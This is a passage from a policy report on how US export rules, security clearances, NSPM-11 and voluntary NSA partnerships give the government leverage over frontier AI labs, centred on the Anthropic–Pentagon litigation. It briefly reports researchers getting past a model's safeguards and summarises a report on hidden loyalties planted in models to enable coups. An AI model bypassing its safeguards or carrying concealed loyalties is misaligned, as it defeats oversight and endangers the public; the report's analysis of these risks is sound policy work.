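An American lab might store a model's weights in Virginia. A British researcher in its London office could open them to fix a fault, and the lab could then send the corrected model to a data center in the United Arab Emirates that serves nearby customers.

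Sending the weights to the researcher's computer takes them out of the United States, so it is an ordinary export. Permission to open the file is not an export by itself, because the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access doesn't count as a release. The lab could avoid the export by letting the researcher run tests on the machines in Virginia and see only the results.

Encryption helps with the second step only while the weights are in transit or storage. The commercial rules generally don't count sending strongly encrypted technology as an export if only the intended recipient can decrypt it. But the data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and sending the key can require the same license as sending the weights.

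The table shows how five sets of rules would treat each step. The last two rows apply only if the government has first classed the weights as military technology or as classified information.

| Rules | The London researcher opens the weights | The Emirati data center gets a copy | Customers there use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial export rules today | Probably no license | Probably no license for the weights, though the chips may need one | No license |
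| January 2025 rule, since dropped | Usually exempt | License, unless an exception applied | No license |
| June 2026 order, since withdrawn | License, at first even for employees | License | License for every foreign user, which in practice meant a halt |
| Arms export rules | License or approved agreement, unless an exemption for Britain applies | License, plus consent for any further transfer | License if the answers contain military technical data |
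| Rules for classified work | Halt, unless the two governments pass the weights to a separate, cleared British entity | Halt, except at a site the US government controls | Halt |

The "No license" entry in the table's first row has exceptions for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and some military uses. A license requirement would be less disruptive than it may appear from the table. Officials have up to 90 days to decide on a commercial license, which is half of a six-month release cycle, but a license usually lasts four years. If it covered an office or a data center rather than a single model, the lab would wait once and then work normally.

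The rules for classified work are much stricter. They forbid contractors' employees to store classified material abroad except at sites under US government control, so an ordinary London office could not hold the weights. A separate British company could receive them through government channels, but its researchers would need permission for each new kind of information their American colleagues wanted to share.

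Google DeepMind has this problem in reverse. If its London staff train a model in Britain, the weights are outside the United States from the start. The diffusion rule also covered weights that companies trained abroad on American-designed chips. A clearance system would be harder to extend, because British researchers would need vetting by their own government. Google would have to move its most sensitive research to the United States or persuade the two governments to supervise it together.

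Even a voluntary arrangement could affect foreign offices. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models. Labs would limit employees' access to a new model for up to 30 days, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. A lab that had to choose which employees kept access might well cut off its foreign offices first.

### How defense firms manage it

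Defense companies already work across borders under agreements with security restrictions. BAE Systems, a British company, owns a large American business that does classified work for the Pentagon under a special security agreement. This agreement, one of the government's remedies for foreign ownership, keeps the British parent away from secrets it has no permission to see. American firms also share technical data with foreign partners, under State Department-approved agreements that list the parties and what each may receive.

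The F-35 fighter is the better comparison for a lab with offices abroad. BAE builds the rear fuselage of every F-35 in northern England, yet in 2009 the United States refused to give any partner, including Britain, the plane's source code. A lab could likewise let a foreign office build products, test models or prepare data without giving it the weights. That would suit a sales office in Tokyo much better than DeepMind, whose London researchers design the models. Each extra partner also gives spies another way in, as the theft of the F-35's designs showed.

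A more promising model is the exemption that the United States created for Britain and Australia in September 2024. Approved companies in the three countries can now exchange most military technology without individual licenses, though some technologies are still excluded. An equivalent for AI could let approved offices in London and San Francisco work together almost as if they were one office. But the exemption came three years after the three governments announced their defense pact, and frontier labs release several generations of models in that time.

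These agreements show that foreign work can continue under strict security, at least among close allies. But each one covers named organizations for a defined purpose, so they are of little use for the Emirati data center or for hundreds of millions of foreign users.

### Whether Britain could still test models early

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests leading models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on the labs to provide it voluntarily.

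In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before sharing with partners. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, without giving it to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

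The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal restored Britain's access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without it and conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. Two days after the reversal became public, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*, noted that it was still unclear whether the unpublished US framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

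Under a defense-style regime, the institute's access would depend on what the rules controlled. If they covered only the weights, the institute could test a model over a secure connection while the weights stayed on American machines. If they covered any use, as the June order did, the lab would need a license first. If officials classified the model, they could still share it with Britain, since the two countries exchange highly secret intelligence and British testers can get clearances from their own government. But American officials would decide what Britain saw, and the lab could not offer more on its own.

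The United States has reasonable grounds to test first, because a model that can find unknown software flaws might expose American networks, and each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. But delaying British tests would also hurt the United States, because the British institute finds flaws that American testers may miss. If Britain could start only after a 30-day American review, the lab would have to postpone the release further or release the model before Britain had finished testing.

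The European Union would be harder to refuse, because its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. If the U.S. government forbade a lab to share a model and the AI Office insisted on testing it, the lab might have to keep the model off the European market to obey both.

### How allies might respond

Allies have accepted dependence on American weapons for decades, but they can usually keep flying a fighter for a while after a political quarrel, while a hosted AI model can be cut off within hours. Someone quoted by SC Media UK contrasted the June order with ordinary export rules, which generally set restrictions in advance so companies can plan for them. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, wrote that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

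Some allies want their own models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes a plan by BAE, Babcock, Thales UK and others to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. It also describes European Commission proposals to expand the computing infrastructure behind such models. A University of Surrey white paper describes direct competition with the United States and China as all but impossible for Britain, and recommends running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch." Local copies would reassure Britain only if they kept working after the US government objected, and they would put American model weights on more machines abroad, which a defense-style regime is meant to prevent.

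Other countries may turn to models whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese ones. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. The June order made this choice look more sensible. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, so foreign customers who lost Fable 5 had a Chinese substitute for at least that task.

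Allies can also work with each other. On October 13, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about the risks of frontier models and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The agreement could spread the cost of testing, but it gives neither country a right to see an American lab's unreleased model.

Britain has been through something similar. Its scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut foreign governments off from American nuclear secrets. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons information with it again. To repeat this with AI, the British government would need far more chips than it has, but one of the world's leading labs is already in London.

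## The power a security relationship gives the government over a company

A defense-style regime would give American officials influence over much more than a lab's foreign business. A government that vets a lab's staff, inspects its buildings and warns it about spies could use those powers to get its way on unrelated matters. The best evidence on whether it would do so is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in the fall of 2025 and is still in the courts.

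### Where the leverage would come from

The government buys too little from AI labs to have much leverage as a customer. But many of the labs' business customers are federal contractors, and they may drop a supplier that the government dislikes.

Security clearances would give officials more power over an AI company. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs. As head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in 2020, Krebs had contradicted Trump's claims of election fraud. SentinelOne had fewer than ten cleared employees, so it lost little. But an AI company whose researchers needed clearances to reach its models would have to stop its main work if the government suspended those clearances. Judges might not help the company, because they have mostly refused to second-guess clearance decisions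 since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

Officials who worked inside a lab, like the resident examiners in one of the November proposals, would hear about its plans early. Managers might avoid decisions that an examiner would dislike, even if the examiner never gave an order. Government hackers who tested the lab's defenses would learn how to get past them. They would also learn what its unreleased models could do, and another agency might then demand access before the lab had decided whether to release them.

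Secrecy makes this pressure harder to resist, because the company can't ask its customers, Congress or the public for support. In 2008 Yahoo fought a secret order to hand over users' data, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost and complied, and the public did not learn of the threat until 2014.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest account of the Anthropic dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The models' terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after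 18 months of vetting and awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on the use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

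On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, and compelling it to supply Claude without limits.

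Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

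The formal paperwork came afterward. On March 2 Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk assessment, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about staying. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times the contract's annual value. The early injunction kept anyone from testing Anthropic's own estimate, but the government did not dispute that customers had begun to reconsider.

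Michael had some reason for concern. He told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it. A commander could reasonably refuse to rely on a product that might require a phone call during a battle. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

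### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers. Lawfare found only one earlier use of either law that had been publicly reported. Anthropic had to sue twice because a different court hears challenges under each law, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years and nobody had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

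The government's security case had also failed. Michael had warned in an assessment that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped pressing the claim. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model, which left officials' distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

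On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The decision depended heavily on how the two laws define a supply-chain risk. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary." The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skillfully, even without a bad motive. The judges wrote that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

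The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Henderson wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

At the hearing in May, the majority judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough for the supply-risk label. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every lab's models are unpredictable, so under this ruling a lab's standing with the Pentagon may depend mostly on whether officials trust it.

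| Government action | What it did | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Ended federal use of Anthropic's technology | The California court ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Covered even business unrelated to the military | Struck down; the government conceded that no law allowed it |
| Designation under the older law | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Struck down as retaliation |
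| Designation under the 2018 law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including work by its contractors | Upheld, and still in force |

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

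### What NSPM-11 adds

While the cases were pending, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, applies to AI used by the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems.

Section 2(c) tells these agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible as a technical rule, because any military would want it and hackers could exploit a supplier's remote access. Anthropic apparently met the technical part already, because it could not reach its installed models. The rule is harder to apply to a purely contractual limit, such as a promise not to use a model for mass surveillance. Such a promise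 doesn't physically prevent anything, but officials could argue that it gives the company a legal means to "prevent use."

As a penalty, section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The requirement also covers work the companies do as subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the company as having failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

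The memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, and because Section 2 is addressed to agencies, it is often unclear what a company would have to do to act against it. One policy in the section is to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay." An official could use this against a lab that repeatedly held models back for more safety testing, although the section may not have been written for that purpose.

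Under Section 3(b), a dispute over military use could also affect a lab's security. An agency may grant a waiver of up to a year to keep working with a disfavored company, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the listed reasons. The same memorandum offers willing labs help against spies. If a lab received that help under a contract, a dispute about autonomous weapons could leave the lab dependent on a waiver that expires within a year.

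Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the underlying argument as being about who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do. Nguyen thinks the memorandum, NSPM-11, settles the question of control in the government's favor but leaves open who decides what is lawful. That open question has mattered more since June, because "all lawful uses" covers more when there are fewer written prohibitions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI outright, and that NSPM-11 provides no such framework.

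### Whose power is more dangerous

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, predicted in 2024 that the US government would gain control of the leading labs without buying them, a process it called "soft nationalization." It expected officials to decide that purely private control of the most advanced AI was incompatible with national security. They would then gradually add security rules, oversight of management, conditions on contracts and other measures, each of which might be reasonable by itself, because these would provide enough control with less legal and political trouble than a takeover. The government has since become more willing to intervene in private companies. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain decisions.

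Control of a lab could matter more than control of a steel company. "AI-Enabled Coups," an April 2025 report from Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The report identifies three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, loyalties hidden inside a model, and a small group's exclusive access to abilities such as advanced hacking. Isolated sites, cleared staff and secret models could contribute to the third danger, because few outsiders would know what the models could do or who was using them.

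Forethought's report warns about company executives as much as about presidents. It recommends strong information security because a thief or a rogue employee could also plant a hidden loyalty in a model. It therefore supports guarding the weights closely while letting several independent bodies see what the models can do and how people use them.

People who fear the companies more than the government can point out that voters can replace a president but not the head of a lab. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A private citizen thus decided what an army could do during a war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking the same kind of veto over military action.

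The comparison with Musk is weaker than it looks. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, could not enforce them technically and offered to help the Pentagon leave. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. As long as several labs sell comparable models, one lab's refusal only inconveniences the military, while a government that can punish refusal affects every lab. If one lab were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would be much more like Musk's, and the case for government control would be stronger.

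Neither fear is enough to decide how much power the government should have over security. A lab's executives may be unaccountable, which is a reason to inspect the lab, but inspectors don't need to decide which military uses the lab must allow.

### Would security help alone have led to this?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon grew out of a sale to the military, which wanted to use the product in ways Anthropic had prohibited. That disagreement would not arise if the government only tested a lab's defenses or screened its job applicants. Nothing in the California ruling suggests that officials exploited what they learned while vetting Anthropic for its clearance. The other large labs also had Pentagon contracts and avoided this treatment by not raising the same objections. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that accepting security help leads to government control.

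Security cooperation continued during the lawsuits. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A lab can apparently be both a designated risk and a security partner, although Judge Lin took this as a sign that officials didn't believe their own designation.

A lab that avoided working with the government would still have been exposed to its power. The Commerce Department's June order on Anthropic's models relied on export law, which applies to a company whether or not it sells to the military or accepts government help. Some critics already describe the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models as licensing.

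The dispute is much better evidence for the narrower claim that officials will use an available security power to win an unrelated argument. They used an anti-sabotage law against a supplier that had openly refused a contract term. A defense-style regime would give them more such powers, and some would be harder to challenge. If Anthropic's researchers had needed clearances to enter their own building, Hegseth could have threatened to suspend the clearances, and a court would have been less likely to intervene.

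How much the risk grows depends on the kind of relationship. Threat warnings that a lab can stop receiving at any time add little to the government's power. Inspections backed by fines add more, and rules that make the lab's daily work depend on permission the government can withdraw add the most.

### Safeguards that might hold

Congress could list in law the grounds on which officials may use each security power. The Anthropic cases suggest that the wording matters a great deal, since "adversary" in one law helped the company and "manipulate" in the other hurt it. An AI security law could state that refusing a contract term or criticizing the government is never a security risk. It shouldn't always require proof of bad intent, because a careless lab can lose its weights without meaning any harm. Officials could order a lab to fix a weakness whatever its motives, but would need evidence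 of hostile intent or foreign control to bar it from government work.

Procedures written into law are not enough if officials can skip them. The older supply-chain law required Hegseth to determine that no milder measure would work and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted in boilerplate that none would work and did not say which he had considered. The Pentagon's own regulations also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

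That failure supports giving security work to an agency that doesn't buy AI. Intelligence agencies have a conflict of interest too. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, but it also collects intelligence and may want to leave a weakness it finds unfixed. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a flawed method of generating random numbers the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. An agency that only protected the labs would have less of a conflict, but it would still need to borrow the NSA's experts.

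Separation works only to the extent that the agency can refuse the president's orders. After Trump's February order, the Treasury, the State Department and six other agencies ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. One of them was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created as an independent body. A new security agency would probably have complied just as fast, unless the law barred it from doing so.

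The courts protected Anthropic, but unevenly. Judge Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's order, a delay that a company with Anthropic's revenue could survive but a small lab might not. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April, during the war with Iran, and didn't decide the case until September. Classified evidence would have made both cases harder for Anthropic. The government filed its entire record in public, and the emails in the California case helped show that its stated reasons were a pretext.

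Advance notice would cost less than a lawsuit and lead to better security decisions. Anthropic would have needed only an afternoon to correct the claim about switching off Claude if anyone had shown it the assessment first. A law could require officials to give a lab their unclassified reasons and time to answer, except in emergencies such as a theft in progress. An emergency order could expire after a set period, such as 14 days, unless a judge extended it.

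A rule against using security powers in other disputes would have to cover information as well as orders. It could bar inspectors from sharing what they learn with purchasing officials, and bar agencies from making security help depend on how a lab lets the military use its models. NSPM-11 would need an exemption so that a lab kept receiving threat warnings after its contract ended.

Congress would have to check whether agencies obeyed, and that has become harder. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately if Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the order also covers subcontractors. A lab under pressure could still complain in public, as Anthropic did, but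 might not be free to show a congressional committee its emails with the government.

Congress could also remove the cause of the original quarrel. Nguyen wants it to write the rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, so that the executive doesn't set those limits alone. A lab would then have less reason to insist on its own limits, and officials would have less reason to punish it for doing so. Horowitz is less hopeful, because accountability works only if the people in charge respect the limits that Congress and the courts set.

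## Voluntary security partnerships with government

A voluntary security partnership between a lab and the government can begin without a new law, but it doesn't oblige the lab to act on the help it gets. Its value depends on how much that help improves the lab's defenses and on whether the lab is actually free to refuse or leave.

### Help that money cannot buy

The government can give a lab secret intelligence about its attackers, which is the main thing the lab can't buy. If the NSA reads a foreign hacking unit's messages, it may learn which servers the unit has rented for an attack that hasn't started. It can remove anything that would reveal its source and pass the servers' addresses to the lab, which can block them and search its old records for earlier connections from them.

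The NSA can also warn companies about software flaws, but a lab can't assume the agency will share every flaw it knows about. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checks whether software is genuine, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. But the agency had used a different Windows flaw for its own spying for about five years before telling Microsoft in 2017, after someone stole the tool that exploited it. North Korean hackers then used that flaw in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

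Government hackers can also run the kind of attack exercises Nevo proposes. The hackers and the lab would agree beforehand which systems are off limits and plant a harmless file where the weights would be. Afterward the hackers would show the lab how they reached the file and which alarms should have gone off. Agencies can also check job applicants against intelligence files and pay for research that the labs would share.

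### What section 4(c) offers

In June 2026 the White House offered most of this help to AI companies in section 4(c) of NSPM-11. It gave the secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies." The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting, shared research, better protection for data centers, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners."

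The words "may include" leave the choice to the agencies. The memorandum itself provides no money, and a lab can't sue for any of the help.

The closest model is the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free services to companies with Pentagon contracts or subcontracts. One service blocks a company's computers from reaching web addresses on a list of malicious sites. Another scans the company's internet-facing equipment and ranks the flaws it finds by urgency. The center also shares nonpublic warnings about hackers who target defense firms.

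These services suit a parts supplier with no security staff better than a frontier lab, which can already scan its own equipment. A top intelligence service can attack from a web address that isn't on any blocklist, and a disloyal employee can attack without one. Voluntary testing does find weaknesses. In a year-long Pentagon pilot that ended in 2022, outside hackers tested public-facing systems at 41 contractors and found about 400 flaws that needed fixing. The pilot did not show that spies stole less afterward.

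The NSA has tens of thousands of contractors to help but only a handful of frontier labs, so it could give each lab far more attention than it gives each contractor. Section 4(c) doesn't require a lab to hold a defense contract, so a lab could get help without selling to the military, which matters for Anthropic while its dispute with the Pentagon continues.

### What has happened since the deadline

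No agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) since October 3, but that is weak evidence that none exists. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and the *Washington Post* reported the next month that the company was turning to the NSA for help. When the privacy group EPIC asked for records of the relationship, the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012.

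Some cooperation predates the deadline. In June, Small Wars Journal (2026) described an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and harden commercial models for national security work. That could make the models safer for the government to use, but it might not make Anthropic's own network harder to break into.

The day after the deadline, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, had no visible part in it. CISA does not have the NSA's conflict of interest over software flaws.

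The task force's public work has mostly concerned model safety rather than theft. On December 3, the task force and the companies set deadlines under a nonbinding accord. The labs are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

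The clearest known result of cooperation concerns encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected. The labs gave officials valuable information without being legally required to, but the warning did not protect the labs' own research from theft.

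### The executive order of June 2

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up another voluntary scheme. The order covers models that are good at hacking but includes little about how labs should protect them. It matters here mainly as a test of whether a voluntary arrangement with security agencies stays voluntary.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified set of tests that measures a model's hacking ability. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners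 together.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, and the order doesn't limit how much longer.

A developer can decline to hand over a model but can't stop the NSA from labeling it. Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objected that developers can't see or contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026).

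The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This promise is narrow. Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created such a system without authority from Congress, and the order doesn't claim any. The clause also doesn't affect other laws, and ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

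### How the framework works in practice

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

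The White House finished the framework in early August but has shared it only with the participating companies. Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The testing program does not cover models with openly published weights. VandeHei reported that by December the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models," but he didn't name them.

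| Step | What the order says | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling a model | The NSA director decides | A developer can't opt out and may not see the assessment |
| Early access | The developer may offer up to 30 days | The NSA says it wants access to every model |
| First users | The developer and the government can choose them together | OpenAI shared its list for GPT-5.6 with officials |
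| Public release | No license required | OpenAI delayed its broad launch at the government's request |

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, calls this de facto licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to a license, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The export order served as an implicit threat to every other lab. Because the rules are secret, an administration could give only one political party early access, or hold back one company's model while a favored competitor released its own.

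Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. As a remedy, Conner proposes a law that allows temporary restrictions but requires disclosure and lets courts review them. The charge of hidden licensing also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made it in June, on the day OpenAI limited its launch.

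The administration doesn't seem to have answered Conner directly. Its general reply is that the order explicitly rules out licensing, and a White House official still called the framework "voluntary" when it was finished, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and urged closer collaboration with industry, according to Starks' *National cyber director* (2026).

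Conner's claim about the effect is better supported than the claim about the motive. Anthropic can't have been punished for declining the framework, because the framework didn't exist until August, and the export order followed a report that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. But other labs could still learn from the episode that the government was able to take a product off the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news," which suggests the company would have chosen differently if it had felt free to. However, VandeHei reports that it's unclear whether every lab paused its encryption work, so labs may still be able to refuse at least some requests.

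Section 4(c) leaves labs freer in principle, because a company can stop accepting threat warnings and still release its models. But the NSA has a central role in both schemes, so a lab that turned away the agency's testers would still depend on the NSA to judge its next model. No public evidence shows that the NSA has let such a refusal affect its judgment, but a cautious executive might expect it to.

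The NSA also wants to use the models, which gives it a reason to ask for more access than a security partner needs. The government's powers can disrupt the NSA's use of them too. Defense One reports that the export dispute temporarily cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5.

Early access can create a new target for spies. If officials run a model inside a government network, there is another copy of the weights to guard. Testing the model through a service that the lab controls avoids this by keeping the weights on the lab's machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections during early access but leaves the details to the framework.

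### Who joins, and what one refusal would do

Most of the leading American companies have joined at least two of the government's voluntary schemes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, has agreements to test models from five of them and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names six companies in the August framework. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed a joint safety commitment in September.

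| Company | CAISI testing | August framework | September commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Not named | Yes |

Participation is high, but none of the three schemes is known to require a particular level of security, so a company could take part in all of them and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its model weights.

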